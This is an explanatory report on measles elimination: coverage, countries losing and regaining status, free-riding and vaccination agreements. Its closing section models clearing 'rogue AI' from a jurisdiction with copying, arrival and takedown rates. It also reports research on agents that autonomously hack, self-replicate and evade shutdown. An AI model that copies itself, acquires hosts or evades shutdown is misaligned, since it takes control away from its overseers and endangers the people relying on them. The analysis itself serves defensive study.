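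Vaccination coverage across the region had begun to recover. Second-dose coverage rose from 79% in 2024 to 85% in 2025, about the same as in 2018. First-dose coverage was 88%. But about 1.5 million children in the Americas had received no measles vaccine in 2024, and higher coverage in later years did not protect children whom clinics had missed in worse years, such as 2020 and 2021. Follow-up campaigns had evidently not reached enough of these children.

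People disagree about how much the US government is to blame. Emily Hilliard, a spokesperson for the health department, attributed the resurgence to vaccination gaps that opened years before the Trump administration took office. The timing supports her, since the Texas outbreak began before Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had led an anti-vaccine organisation, became health secretary. Kennedy has also pointed out that Canada and Mexico did worse, which was true in 2025. Canada had about twenty times as many cases per person as the United States that year, even though its government promoted vaccination throughout, so American politics was not the only cause of the resurgence in North America.

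But his critics mainly object to the response. Many scientists blame the administration for spreading misinformation about vaccines and impeding a quick, strong effort against the outbreaks, according to a KFF Health News article in The Salt Lake Tribune. The administration had also cut millions of dollars from state programmes that immunise children. Those decisions could not have caused the first cases in Texas, but they could well have prolonged later outbreaks. The comparison with Canada looked less favourable to the US by November 2026, when Canada had stopped its outbreak and US cases were still rising. There is no good estimate of how much shorter the US outbreaks would have been under a different policy.

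### A forecast of endemic measles

In April 2025, three months into the Texas outbreak, Kiang, Bubar and colleagues published *Modeling Reemergence of Vaccine-Eliminated Infectious Diseases Under Declining Vaccination in the US* in the medical journal JAMA. They simulated 25 years of measles in every state. If vaccination rates did not change, measles became endemic again in 83% of the simulations, after an average of about 21 years, and caused 851,300 cases over the 25 years. If vaccination fell by half, measles became endemic again in about five years. If vaccination rose by 5%, there were only 5,800 cases over the 25 years.

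PAHO withdrew the US's elimination status 19 months after the forecast appeared. The forecast of 21 years would have been badly wrong as a prediction of that decision, but the model and PAHO define "endemic" differently. Under PAHO's rule, one long chain of transmission with a modest number of cases is enough. The model simulated infections but not virus sequences, so its test depended on how much measles was spreading in the whole population.

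On that measure, the United States has not yet reached what the model describes. The forecast averages about 34,000 cases a year, most of them late in the period, and the country had 5,412 in the first ten and a half months of 2026. The most optimistic scenario has fared worst. It projected 5,800 cases over 25 years with slightly better vaccination, and the United States had more than that in 2025 and 2026 combined.

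A May 2026 letter in *The Lancet* was more accurate about the date than the JAMA forecast. It put the United States at high risk of losing its elimination status that November, as CIDRAP reported. That prediction was much easier to make, because outbreaks had already been continuous for 16 months. The main test of the JAMA forecast will come in the 2030s, when annual US cases should reach the tens of thousands if its central scenario is right.

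## Countries outside the Americas that lost or regained elimination

At least 13 countries outside the Americas have lost measles elimination status since 2016, and the United Kingdom has lost it twice. Eleven of them are in WHO's European Region, which has 53 member countries and extends into Central Asia. The region's commission requires 36 months without endemic transmission before it verifies elimination or restores a lost status.

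### The record by country

Europe's commission began work in 2012 and recorded its first losses in its review of 2018, when Albania, Czechia, Greece and the United Kingdom lost their status, according to WHO's *European Region loses ground in effort to eliminate measles* (2019). Lithuania, Slovakia and Uzbekistan kept their status in that review but had lost it by the end of 2022, as had Cambodia and Mongolia in the Western Pacific, according to CDC, which gives no years. The three later European losses almost certainly date from 2019 or 2020, because the region reported only 99 cases in 2021. Lithuania had the highest rate of measles in the European Union in late 2019, at 306.5 cases per million people, according to the *Monthly measles and rubella monitoring report* (2019) from ECDC, the EU's disease control agency.

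WHO's *14th meeting of the European Regional Verification Commission for Measles and Rubella* (2025) reports six more losses in the review of 2024. The commission decided on them in September 2025, but WHO waited for every country involved to sign off before publishing them in January 2026, according to Respiratory Therapy's *8 nations lose measles elimination status*.

Where known, the years in the table are those the commissions reviewed, so the announcements often came later. "By" marks the first year a country is known to have had the status.

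| Country | Verified | Lost | Regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | By 2017 | 2018 | By 2024 |
| Czechia | By 2017 | 2018 | By 2024 |
| Greece | By 2017 | 2018 | By 2024 |
| United Kingdom | 2016 | 2018, then 2024 | 2021, then lost again |
| Lithuania | By 2018 | 2019 or 2020 | By 2024 |
| Slovakia | By 2018 | 2019 or 2020 | By 2024 |
| Uzbekistan | By 2018 | 2019 or 2020, then 2024 | Perhaps never in full |
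| Cambodia | By 2018 | Between 2019 and 2022 | Not by September 2026 |
| Mongolia | Before 2022 | Between 2016 and 2022 | Not by September 2026 |
| Austria | 2018 | 2024 | No |
| Armenia | By 2018 | 2024 | No |
| Azerbaijan | By 2018 | 2024 | No |
| Spain | By 2018 | 2024 | No |

The true number of losses is probably higher. Antoni, Ferrari and colleagues (2025), in *Progress towards measles elimination*, count three European countries (as of the end of 2023) and one in South-East Asia where measles had become endemic again after verification, but do not name them. Statens Serum Institut (2026), Denmark's public health institute, names the 12 European countries that had endemic measles then, and none of them is in the table. If both sources are right, three countries gained elimination status after 2018 and lost it by the end of 2023. Tajikistan had the status in 2018, but by 2024 it could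 show only 12 months without endemic transmission, so its status must have lapsed in between.

### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom gained elimination status in 2016, although its second-dose coverage had been only 89.3% in 2014. In 2018 it had 1,250 cases, 120 of them imported, according to WHO's *Eighth meeting of the European Regional Verification Commission for Measles and Rubella* (2019). Among five-year-olds, 95.2% had received one dose and 87.8% had received two. If R0 is 12, that coverage would put R at about 0.95, while the imported share of cases gives 0.90. Both estimates are only slightly below 1, the threshold for sustained spread. In London, fewer than 80% of children had received a second dose.

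The United Kingdom lost its elimination status because the commission could not rule out continuous transmission, although it never identified a chain that had lasted 12 months. British laboratories had documented many separate importations and several distinct lineages. But some outbreaks began with a patient who had neither travelled nor met a foreign visitor, and laboratories had not genotyped 91 isolated cases. In the same review, Austria gained elimination status even though its second-dose coverage was also too low. The commission praised Austria's data, which were good enough to tell one chain from another.

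The United Kingdom regained its measles elimination status in 2021. This required 36 months without endemic transmission, which must have been 2019 to 2021. The pandemic kept people at home for most of that time, and there is no sign that vaccination had improved. By 2024, second-dose coverage had dropped to 84.4%, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *UK and certain European countries lose WHO's measles-free status*.

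New outbreaks began in late 2023. England had 2,911 laboratory-confirmed cases in 2024, the most since 2012, and 957 in 2025, when a child died, according to Gavi's *What does it mean to lose measles-free status*. This time the commission found, based on the 2024 data, that measles had become endemic again, and a WHO spokesperson blamed the wider European resurgence on "persistent immunity gaps", according to WHO's *Six countries have re-established endemic measles transmission based on 2024 reporting* (2026).

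Over the decade, British vaccination coverage declined slowly, while exposure to imported measles rose and fell sharply. Reported cases in the European Region rose from 4,440 in 2016 to more than 80,000 in 2018, fell to 99 in 2021, then rose again. Britain's elimination status followed those swings much more closely than it followed coverage. The decline in coverage still mattered because it left more people unprotected each time the virus came back.

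### How often countries lose status and how long recovery takes

By the end of 2018, 39 European countries had achieved verified elimination at some point. Eleven of them (28%) had lost it at least once by the end of 2024, an average of just under 5% a year. At that rate, half of the 39 would have lost it at least once within about 15 years of 2018. In the Americas, six of 35 countries lost their status in the ten years after the region's verification in 2016, or about 2% a year.

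The losses were closely bunched, which these averages don't show. Seven of the European countries first lost elimination between 2018 and 2020, none did in the next three years, and four did in 2024. A country's risk in a given year therefore depended heavily on how much measles was circulating around it.

Other regions add little to this comparison. In the Western Pacific, all 29 countries and areas with verified elimination still had it in September 2026, according to WHO's *From verification to action* (2026). But that count excludes Cambodia and Mongolia, which had already lost their status. Most of the region's verified countries had also gained the status only since 2024. The Eastern Mediterranean had four verified countries in 2024 and no recorded losses, though its commission did not meet in 2020 or 2021. Worldwide, 92 countries had verified elimination in November 2026, down from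 95 at the end of 2025, according to Global Issues' *Measles deaths hit historic low* (2026). The drop equals the number of losses in the Americas that month.

Nine of the countries in the table first lost their status before 2023, and six of those regained it. The United Kingdom took three years, the minimum under the European rule. Albania seems to have taken about six years, and Lithuania and Slovakia four or five, because Vaccines Today's *Measles in Europe* (2026) presents the three countries' 36 months without endemic transmission as good news from the latest review. Uzbekistan had stopped endemic transmission by the end of 2023 but may not have completed its 36 months before measles took hold again.

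Cambodia and Mongolia have not regained elimination. *Progress Toward Regional Measles Elimination* (Patel, Dumolard and colleagues, 2019) cited Cambodia as a country that had found and closed its immunity gaps, but warned that it bordered countries with endemic measles. Cambodia lost its elimination status within four years. Mongolia had 13,335 cases between April 2025 and March 2026, or about one for every 260 people, the highest rate in the world according to WHO's *Measles Global Situation Update* (2026).

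### What the pandemic did for the recoveries

Europe reported 106,130 measles cases in 2019, 10,945 in 2020 and 99 in 2021. First-dose coverage fell slightly over the same period, from 96% to 94%, so vaccination cannot explain the drop in cases. CDC suggests it was caused by pandemic restrictions, disrupted surveillance, and immunity among the many people infected between 2017 and 2019. Weaker surveillance must have hidden some cases, since laboratories worldwide received 57% fewer samples in 2020 than in 2019. But reported cases in Europe fell by 99.9% in two years, so most of the decline was real.

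All seven European countries that lost their status between 2018 and 2020 had probably stopped endemic transmission by 2021, and the pandemic helped at least some of them. Antoni and colleagues report that distancing cut several outbreaks short, while the number of people susceptible to measles kept growing as vaccination coverage fell. A country could therefore meet the 36-month rule while becoming more vulnerable to reimported measles.

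The British recovery is the weakest evidence of real improvement, because about two of its three qualifying years fell in the pandemic. The recoveries of Albania, Lithuania and Slovakia are stronger evidence. If they reached 36 months only in the latest review, their qualifying period ran through 2024, when the EU and its closest neighbours had 35,212 cases, according to ECDC. Czechia and Greece also had elimination status at the end of 2024, so five of the seven countries had it after the first year of heavy exposure since the pandemic. Any of them could still lose it in a later review because of an outbreak that began during 2024.

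### Did the losers have lower coverage or more importation?

The commission's report on 2018 gives the fullest figures for countries that lost elimination status. The vaccination coverage figures for Greece come from a survey in 2012 and 2013.

| Country | Cases in 2018 | Imported | First dose | Second dose | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | 1,469 | 21 | 94.1% | 96.3% | Tirana; adults with only one dose |
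| Czechia | 207 | 45 | 97.0% | 83.6% | Prague; unvaccinated adults |
| Greece | 2,291 | 3 | 93% | 83% | Roma communities; adults |
| United Kingdom | 1,250 | 120 | 95.2% | 87.8% | London; young adults |

National vaccination coverage does not reliably distinguish the countries that lost elimination status from those that kept it. Albania lost its status with second-dose coverage above the 95% target. In the same report, the commission warned of low or inadequate coverage in Austria, Croatia, Ireland, Luxembourg and Montenegro, but of these only Austria had lost its status by 2024. Armenia and Azerbaijan both lost their status, although the commission had raised no concern about their coverage and had asked them only for better genotype data.

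The number of imported cases is no better a guide. Albania had about 26 times as many per person as Greece, though Greek investigators probably missed some. Israel had nearly 100 importations in 2018, almost as many as the United Kingdom, which has about seven times its population. Israel kept its status that year, but it may only have had more time left before losing it, since its outbreak continued into 2019. Israel sent the commission no report for 2024.

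Gaps in immunity among adults and in particular areas are a more promising explanation. All four countries had many unprotected adults, whom childhood coverage figures leave out, and three had poor coverage in their capitals. In Prague only 71.3% of children had received a second dose. The imported share of Czechia's cases gives a national R of 0.78, at which an importation should almost never start a chain that lasts a year, so either R was much higher in parts of the country or investigators mistook several chains for one. But low coverage in a capital isn't decisive, because the commission was also worried about coverage in Dublin, and Ireland kept its status.

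Importation helps explain when countries lost their status. The 2018 losses came during a European surge in which Ukraine, which had never eliminated measles, had 64% of the cases. The four countries that lost elimination had only about 6%, so they did not create the surge. Europe's first-dose coverage rose from 93% in 2016 to 95% in 2018. The immunity gaps were mostly old, and the surge brought the virus to them more often.

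Only 11 of the 39 countries lost elimination, so it is hard to draw many further conclusions. At least seven of the 39 have fewer than a million people: Andorra, Iceland, Luxembourg, Malta, Monaco, Montenegro and San Marino. All seven had elimination status in both 2018 and 2024, some despite poor vaccination coverage. In a small population, measles may run out of people to infect before a chain of transmission has lasted a year, which would make these countries look better protected than they are. But even if size made no difference, there would be about an 8% chance that none of the seven would be among the 11 that lost elimination.

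## Why each country's protection depends on its neighbours

A neighbour's outbreak can expose immunity gaps that have existed for years, as happened in four European countries in 2018. Such outbreaks pose a greater risk the closer a country's R is to 1. Suppose a country with an R of 0.95 receives 60 importations a year, and about 1 in 200 starts a chain lasting 12 months. The chance of such a chain starting in a given year is 26%. If outbreaks next door triple the country's importations, the chance rises to 59%. If the country's R were 0.8, the chance would stay below 4% even after importations tripled.

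### Free-riding and inability to act

When one country vaccinates more, it sends fewer infected travellers abroad, so its neighbours have less reason to fund their own programmes and may free-ride by doing less. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Eradication versus control*, calls disease control a "strategic substitute" for this reason. Each government can respond sensibly to what the others are doing, and all of them can still end up with less protection than they would have chosen together.

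Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication*, modelled this with identical countries that keep a disease under control without eliminating it. An unvaccinated person's risk depends partly on how many unprotected people there are at home, with weight α, and partly on how many there are abroad, with weight 1 − α. His formulas imply that governments acting alone leave

2/(1 + α)

times as many people unvaccinated as would be best for all the countries together. If the best joint coverage is 90% and a tenth of the weight is on infection from abroad, governments acting alone choose 89.5%. If half the weight is on infection from abroad, they choose 86.7%. So free-riding costs little coverage unless countries are closely connected, although a few percentage points matter a good deal for measles.

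A country may also vaccinate too little because it lacks the means to do more. India stood to gain about $150 million a year from ending smallpox, and the extra cost of eliminating it there was only about $17 million. As Barrett points out, India had every incentive to succeed, but its attempt failed for lack of technical and managerial expertise. Venezuela was in a similar position with measles in 2017. A penalty might persuade a free-riding country to vaccinate more, but it would have made Venezuela's shortages worse.

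Few if any governments in the Americas clearly let measles vaccination decline because their neighbours were vaccinating. Venezuela's programme collapsed along with its economy, and most patients in Canada's outbreak were unvaccinated, although the vaccine was free. Free-riding by governments may still have contributed to years of underfunding, but there is much better evidence that some governments were unable to vaccinate and that some people refused the vaccine.

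### A model of vaccination agreements

Klepac, Megiddo and colleagues (2016), in *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, investigated whether countries could overcome free-riding by forming a voluntary coalition. In their model, everyone in a country is susceptible, infected or immune. The government chooses what share of babies to vaccinate, and infected people on short trips carry the disease between countries. Each government's total cost is

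cost of vaccination + cost of infection.

Vaccination costs climb steeply with coverage, so reaching 80% costs about five times as much as reaching 20%. Infection costs are proportional to the number of people infected once the disease settles at a steady level. A government acting alone picks the coverage that minimises its own total cost, given what its neighbours are doing.

Governments first decide whether to join the coalition. Members then choose the vaccination coverage that minimises their combined cost, allowing for how outsiders will respond, and each outsider chooses the coverage that minimises its own cost. Members count the infections they prevent in one another, so coverage inside the coalition rises whenever a country joins. A country that leaves can expect the remaining members to reduce their coverage. The coalition is stable if no member could save money by leaving and no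 outsider could save money by joining.

With identical countries, the only stable coalition had three members. Every country would have been better off under full cooperation, which gave higher vaccination coverage at a lower cost. But a large coalition suppresses the disease so well that each member does better by leaving, because it can pay for less vaccination and still receive few infections from the others.

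The result changed when members could restrict travel to and from countries outside the coalition. Restrictions reduce importations into the coalition and how much outsiders benefit from its vaccination, but they also harm both sides. In simulations with 15 countries, an incomplete coalition imposed restrictions only if it had at least ten members, or at least six if restrictions were less harmful. This made the threat of restrictions credible enough that all 15 countries preferred to stay in the coalition, and it never had to impose them.

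Such a threat would probably not be credible for measles. Klepac and colleagues cite an estimate that extensive travel restrictions would cost the United States 0.8% of its GDP, or more than $130 billion in 2013. No government is likely to accept a loss on that scale to punish a neighbour for low measles vaccination coverage. Asking travellers for proof of vaccination, which the model allows for, would be much cheaper but would isolate the country less.

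Payments between countries might work better. In a second set of simulations, nobody could restrict travel, and the cost of each infection ranged from 1 unit in the first of eight countries to 15 in the eighth. When each country acted alone, the first did not vaccinate. The eighth vaccinated more than 80% of its babies, above the model's herd immunity threshold, but never reached zero infections because cases kept arriving from its neighbours. Under full cooperation, the first country's coverage rose to more than 30%. The extra vaccination saved its neighbours more than it cost, though the two countries with the lowest infection costs were worse off than when acting alone. The others could afford to compensate them, because the coalition's total cost fell when the last country joined, whichever country that was.

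Several assumptions limit what this implies for measles. The simulations use an R0 of 5, which puts the threshold at 80%, below the 92% to 94% implied by the conventional R0 range for measles. More importantly, in the example with identical countries, the best joint policy leaves some infection in circulation, so the model shows how countries might cooperate to control a disease but little about how they could keep a region clear of it. Chains of infection in the model cannot die out by chance, and there are no outside donors. The results also depend on how much people travel. Klepac and colleagues set movement at 10 or 20 times the rate of births and deaths. In 2005 Europe had about 49 international tourist arrivals for every birth, while Africa had little more than one, so the temptation to free-ride should vary a great deal between regions.

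All 35 countries in the Americas joined the campaign against measles without any threat of sanctions, probably in part because most of the benefit of measles vaccination stays in the country that pays for it. *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?* (Sicuri, Evans and Tediosi, 2015) summarises a 2002 analysis by Acharya and colleagues, which put the extra cost of eliminating measles in Latin America and the Caribbean at $244 million and the savings on treatment at $208 million. Those savings covered 85% of the extra cost, without counting the lives saved. Shared purchasing also kept the vaccine cheap. Even so, many countries missed the campaign's coverage targets.

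### How linked populations re-seed each other

In a small population, measles tends to die out and stay away until enough children have been born to support another outbreak. Sustained transmission typically takes a population of more than 300,000, according to *Structure, space and size*, a study of measles in England and Wales before vaccination. Smaller towns had periods without measles until infected people from London and other large cities brought it back. Epidemiologists call this re-seeding, or a rescue effect, because the virus survives across the group of towns even though it keeps disappearing from individual ones. Vaccination reduces the supply of susceptible children, so measles begins to die out in larger populations too, and the virus depends more on re-seeding.

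Metcalf, Hampson and colleagues (2013), in *Persistence in Epidemic Metapopulations*, estimated the effect of isolation by comparing 40 island countries with 138 others, reasoning that islands are harder to reach and should receive fewer infections. After they adjusted for the number of unvaccinated children, economic development and the share of migrants, measles was about 1.5 times as likely to disappear from island countries as from other countries from one year to the next, though the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.07 to 2.16. Being an island is a crude measure of isolation, since it groups the United Kingdom with remote Pacific states, and a year without reported cases may only mean that nobody found them.

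A little movement between countries can delay a disease's eradication more than a lot of movement. In *The potential impact of immunization campaign budget re-allocation on global eradication* (2011), Fitzpatrick and Bauch simulated three hypothetical childhood diseases in countries with the populations of India, Nigeria and Afghanistan. The countries concentrated their immunization campaigns on one disease at a time. With no movement of infected people, they eradicated all three diseases by 2025. With a little movement, eradication usually slipped to 2100 or 2125, because whenever a disease was about to vanish from one country, infected people brought it back from another. At the paper's standard rate of movement, one person in 10,000 per year, eradication came in 2030, and at higher rates it came in 2025 again.

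Heavy movement helps because it can synchronise epidemics. If the disease peaks in every country at once, it also becomes rare in all of them together, and none has enough cases left to re-seed the others. *Optimizing Real-Time Vaccine Allocation in a Stochastic SIR Model* gives a small example of this synchronisation, in which outbreaks in two simulated cities became more correlated as the connection between them grew stronger.

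The predicted dates are not very reliable. When Fitzpatrick and Bauch raised the movement rate for India alone from 0.05% to 0.06% a year, eradication moved from 2060 to 2168. Their model also treats a disease as gone from a country once fewer than one person is infected, and lowering that cut-off to 0.01 of a person delayed eradication from 2030 to 2066. The general point about synchrony is sounder, but synchrony helps only if it includes every place where the virus survives. If measles is rare throughout the Americas but common in Europe and Asia in the same year, travellers can still bring it back.

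### Why the least successful country decides the outcome

Eradication is a weakest-link good, meaning that the country that does least determines the result for everyone. In Barrett's notation, where pᵢ is the immunised share of country i's population and p_c is the herd immunity threshold, the world eradicates a disease only if

min(p₁, p₂, …, p_N) ≥ p_c.

Very high vaccination coverage in one country cannot make up for low coverage in another. Likewise, a region loses its measles elimination status if any one of its countries does, so the Americas lost theirs in 2025 because of Canada alone.

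Weakest-link problems can be fairly easy to solve when every country would want to eliminate the disease once all the others had. Governments then only need to be confident that the others will do so, which Barrett calls a coordination game. But the last country may not find elimination worthwhile even then, because it would pay the whole cost of its campaign and receive only a small part of the worldwide benefit. It also has less to gain from a campaign once its neighbours have succeeded, because it no longer imports infections from them. Barrett treats this situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which somebody has to pay or compel the last country to eliminate the disease.

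WHO cannot compel governments to act. According to Barrett, it relied during the polio campaign on naming countries that were falling behind. Withdrawing a country's elimination status puts similar pressure on its government, but the mild response in Washington in November 2026 suggests that this pressure can be weak.

In November 2026, 92 countries had verified elimination of measles while the virus still circulated elsewhere. Barrett's model has no stable outcome in which some countries eliminate a disease and others do not, but it assumes that all countries are identical. The real split arose mainly because rich countries found elimination worthwhile and could manage it, while many poor ones could not.

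This mixed situation is expensive to maintain. *Optimal Disease Eradication* (Barrett and Hoel, 2007) showed that when eradication is feasible, vaccinating at a high rate forever is never the best policy. It is better either to vaccinate at a low rate or to eradicate the disease and stop vaccinating. Countries without endemic measles have been vaccinating at a high rate for decades, but they cannot eradicate the disease alone, and dropping to a low rate would bring it back.

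### Why effort fades as cases become rare

The last few cases are the hardest to prevent because they tend to occur in remote places, war zones and communities that distrust vaccination. A country must keep paying for its whole programme while it looks for them. Klepac, Metcalf and colleagues (2013) note in *Towards the endgame and beyond* that, other things being equal, elimination takes twice as long at an R of 0.75 as at 0.5. The cost of each case prevented therefore rises just as the disease stops looking like a serious problem.

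Parents also have less incentive to vaccinate when measles is rare. An unvaccinated child is then unlikely to be exposed to it, partly because other people's children are vaccinated, so even a tiny risk of side effects can seem more important than the risk of measles. This is free-riding by individuals, although many parents who refuse the vaccine make no such calculation. Meanwhile, the number of susceptible people grows unnoticed. Klepac and colleagues (2013) describe how a "honeymoon period" of low incidence after a mass vaccination campaign can end in a very large outbreak, as it did in Mongolia in 2001 and Burkina Faso in 2009.

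Governments and donors also shift their attention to other problems. Smallpox survived in Ethiopia in a mild form when famine was a much bigger problem there. According to *Some lessons for malaria from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative*, funding gaps are most threatening in the late stage of eradication, because the disease is by then rarely a national priority. When *Challenges to global measles eradication* appeared, the polio programme, which was meant to take 12 years, was nearing the end of its third decade, and its missed deadlines and overspending had discouraged donors from fully backing an attempt to eradicate measles.

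One country's lapse can be costly for the rest. Nigeria stopped immunising against polio between 2002 and 2003 after a vaccine scare, and the virus spread to other countries. Between 2003 and 2009, African countries that had been free of wild polio needed $850 million to deal with imported outbreaks. When Fitzpatrick and Bauch simulated a three-year break in campaigns in Nigeria alone, all three countries in their model reached eradication three years late with a generous budget, and far later with a tight one. They also write that a six-year break in all three countries caused worse setbacks than a three-year break, but in their own cost figures eradication took 47 years after the six-year break and 68 after the three-year one.

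### Can rich countries pay for their neighbours?

If the weakest country decides the outcome, richer countries have a reason to help it. Smallpox is the best example. International contributions covered about $98 million of the campaign's $298 million cost, and the affected countries paid the rest. The United States alone saved about $150 million a year once it could stop vaccinating. Barrett values that saving at about $5 billion, so the United States would have gained fifty times its outlay if it had paid the entire international share alone.

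Even so, the money was slow to come. WHO's first resolution on smallpox eradication provided little funding, and over the next seven years the disease disappeared from about 30 countries but remained in the Indian subcontinent, Indonesia, Brazil and most of sub-Saharan Africa, according to Miller, Barrett and Henderson, in *Control and Eradication*. The intensified programme that began in 1967 had an annual budget of $2.4 million. In its first seven years, cash donations from all countries came to less than $200,000 a year. Barrett suggests that the United States held back partly in the hope that others would contribute, and that no group at home lobbied hard for a benefit spread so thinly. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, concludes that success was not inevitable, even with benefits more than 400 times the cost. (That ratio appears to count only the international contributions.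 Against total spending, Klepac and colleagues (2013) give 159 to 1, which is still enormous.)

Rich countries have less reason to pay for controlling measles abroad than for eradicating it. Barrett argued in 2004 that they had already protected themselves by eliminating the disease at home, so any money they gave would be aid. That was too strong even then, and it looks weaker now. Outbreaks in Canada and Mexico did much to start the US resurgence of 2025, so the United States would have gained something from less measles there. But it would still have had to keep vaccinating, and most of the financial return on eradicating smallpox came from being able to stop vaccinating.

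Countries sometimes pay to protect themselves from a disease in neighbouring countries. Klepac and colleagues (2013) report that the European Union finances rabies vaccination in a belt 100 kilometres wide to keep infected foxes from bringing the disease back. In the Americas, countries with spare rabies vaccine or more money help those struggling to eliminate the disease in dogs.

Several countries helped Bolivia fight measles. In July 2025, about three months after the outbreak began, Brazil donated some 600,000 doses, which allowed Bolivia to extend its campaign to everyone aged 1 to 14, according to MercoPress' *Bolivia ups measles vaccination with Brazilian donation* (2025). India sent another 300,000 that month, as The Tribune's *India sends 300,000 Measles and Rubella vaccine doses to Bolivia amid outbreak* reports. Canada, which had a much larger outbreak of its own, paid for surveillance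 and mobile vaccination teams, and Bolivia administered more than a million doses in all, according to PAHO. Vaccination probably caused much of the fall in cases in 2026, but the help did not end transmission within 12 months, and Bolivia lost its elimination status.

Brazil has also helped Venezuela, from which it imported measles in 2018. In July 2026 it sent 1.15 million vaccine doses after two earthquakes, although only 102,000 protected against measles, according to PAHO (2026). Such donations help countries that are short of vaccine or of people to deliver it. They would have done little for the communities at the centre of Canada's outbreak, where the vaccine was already free.

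## What clearing rogue AI from a jurisdiction would mean

A country can be free of endemic measles while infected travellers keep arriving, as long as the chains of infection they start end soon. A country could be clear of rogue AI in a similar sense, but the terms need new definitions. For example, a person with measles recovers or dies within weeks, while a rogue AI's files can sit unused for years and still work.

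### Copies, hosts, arrivals and takedowns

The core of an AI model is its weights, the billions of numbers it acquires during training. A stored copy is a file containing those numbers and does nothing on its own. A running copy is a computer process that uses the weights to act. It also needs software that turns the model's output into actions, such as sending a message, and feeds the results back to the model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) treats this repeated cycle of planning, acting and observing as the feature that makes a language model an agent.

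A host is any hardware that can run a copy of the AI. The largest models need many specialised chips working together, while some smaller ones need only one and so have many more possible hosts.

An arrival happens when a copy or a person outside the country starts a copy running inside it. A file that crosses the border but never runs is not an arrival, just as a vial of measles virus in a laboratory freezer is not a case. A takedown stops a running copy and prevents it from restarting on the same host. Stopping the process but leaving the file in place would achieve little, because whatever started the copy could start it again minutes later.

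Clearing a country of rogue AI can only sensibly mean removing the running copies. If a developer has published a model's weights, many people hold the file legally, and no government could find every copy. Stored copies still matter, because any of them could become a running copy without crossing a border. Measles has no real equivalent to a stored copy, because people who have recovered do not become infectious again.

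Clearing also concerns where copies run rather than where they do harm. A copy in a holdout jurisdiction could attack a bank in a cleared one over the internet without copying itself there. Clearing a country would deny the AI the use of hardware there, which limits how many copies can run, but the country would still need ordinary defences against cyberattack.

### When a population of copies persists

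Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, consider AI systems that pay for their own computing and start new copies of themselves. Such a population can outlast the loss of any one copy. They expect it to persist when

copying rate > takedown rate.

Suppose each running copy starts b new copies a month, and the authorities take down copies at a rate of d per copy per month. A copy then lasts 1/d months on average and starts b/d others in that time. The ratio b/d corresponds to R for measles, and the population of copies can sustain itself only if the ratio is above 1.

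The copying rate depends on how easily a copy can get hosts. It could break into them or rent them, and if it rents, its income has to cover the cost. Qu and colleagues found little evidence that agents could support themselves financially for long, citing a test in which a leading agent completed only 2.5% of a set of freelance projects to a professional standard. That result is weak evidence about what agents can earn now, because it dates from 2025 and they have improved quickly since. It also doesn't apply to copies that break into their hosts, since they don't have to pay for computing.

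### A model with arrivals

The persistence condition describes a population with no outside source. A cleared jurisdiction on a connected network has one, so the model needs a third number, m, for arrivals per month. If n is the expected number of running copies in the country, then

monthly change in n = m + bn − dn.

When d is greater than b, n settles at the level where arrivals and local copying exactly balance takedowns:

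n = m/(d − b).

Suppose 10 copies of a rogue AI arrive in a jurisdiction each month, each running copy starts new ones at a rate of b = 0.5 a month, and the authorities remove each copy at a rate of d = 2 a month. On average, a copy then lasts about two weeks and starts 0.25 new copies. The expected number of running copies settles at 10/(d − b) = 10/1.5, or about 7. The authorities carry out about 13 takedowns a month, 10 of copies that arrived from outside and about three of copies that started locally.

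These seven copies change from month to month, and no chain lasts long. Yet if arrivals, copying and takedowns happen independently and at random, the country has no running copies only 0.3% of the time, or a little over two hours a month. A government that defined "clear" as zero copies would almost always fail its own test, even if it removed every copy within weeks. The definition that carries over from measles counts a country as clear when the copies inside it cannot sustain their own numbers, which means that d is greater than b.

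If border filtering cut arrivals from ten a month to one, the average would fall to 0.7 copies and the country would have no copies 56% of the time. Faster takedowns lower b/d but fewer arrivals do not, so filtering would not stop growth in a country where b already exceeded d. In the table, m stays at 10 and b at 0.5, the country starts with no copies, and only the takedown rate varies.

| Takedown rate d | Average life of a copy | b/d | Expected copies after 1 year | Expected copies after 5 years |
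|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2 weeks | 0.25 | 7 | 7 |
| 1.0 | 1 month | 0.50 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 7 weeks | 0.83 | 70 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 2 months | 1.00 | 120 | 600 |
| 0.4 | 10–11 weeks | 1.25 | 232 | about 40,000 |

The last three rows differ by a factor of about three after one year and by a factor of 400 after five. A government with only its first year of data could easily mistake a growing population of copies for one that was levelling off, particularly if it was also getting better at finding them.

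Applied to rogue AI, the 12-month rule for measles would be stricter than requiring only that d exceed b. At d = 2, essentially no chain would last a year. At d = 0.6, about one arrival in 15 would start a chain that did, so a country with 120 arrivals a year would have about eight such chains start every year, even though its rogue AI population never grew beyond about 100. Nobody has agreed on a period for AI, and 12 months has no special meaning for software. A government that wanted a safe margin could instead set a maximum for b/d.

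All these rates are made up for illustration. Nobody has measured b or d for a rogue AI at large, and the model leaves out at least two things that would make clearing harder.

Arrivals depend on what happens abroad. If the number of copies in holdout jurisdictions doubled, a cleared country might receive 20 arrivals a month instead of 10, and the average number of copies there would rise from 7 to 13 even if its defences stayed the same. If takedowns outpaced copying in every country, arrivals would eventually stop. This would be the counterpart of eradicating measles, except that stored copies could still bring the AI back.

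The other is that investigators have limited capacity. Suppose they can manage two takedowns per copy per month, but no more than 50 in total. With seven copies in the country, they are well below that limit. If a sudden wave brought the number to 60, they could still reduce it, because 50 takedowns exceed the 40 new copies expected that month. Above 80 copies, however, arrivals and local copying add more than 50 a month, and the population grows without limit. A country could therefore stay clear for years and then lose control within a week if a wave pushed the number past 80, without any change in b or in the skill of its investigators. Health departments face a similar limit with contact tracing, but large measles outbreaks eventually slow down as people become immune. Hardware cleared of one copy is just as usable by the next, unless somebody repairs the weakness that let the first one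 in.

### What is known about the threat

In a 2024 analysis of "rogue replication", METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, described agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). At the time, this was mostly a question about future systems. Air and colleagues tested several current models, including some whose weights anyone can download, and found that they could copy a working model to other computers without human help, although the models often failed and the computers had weak defences.

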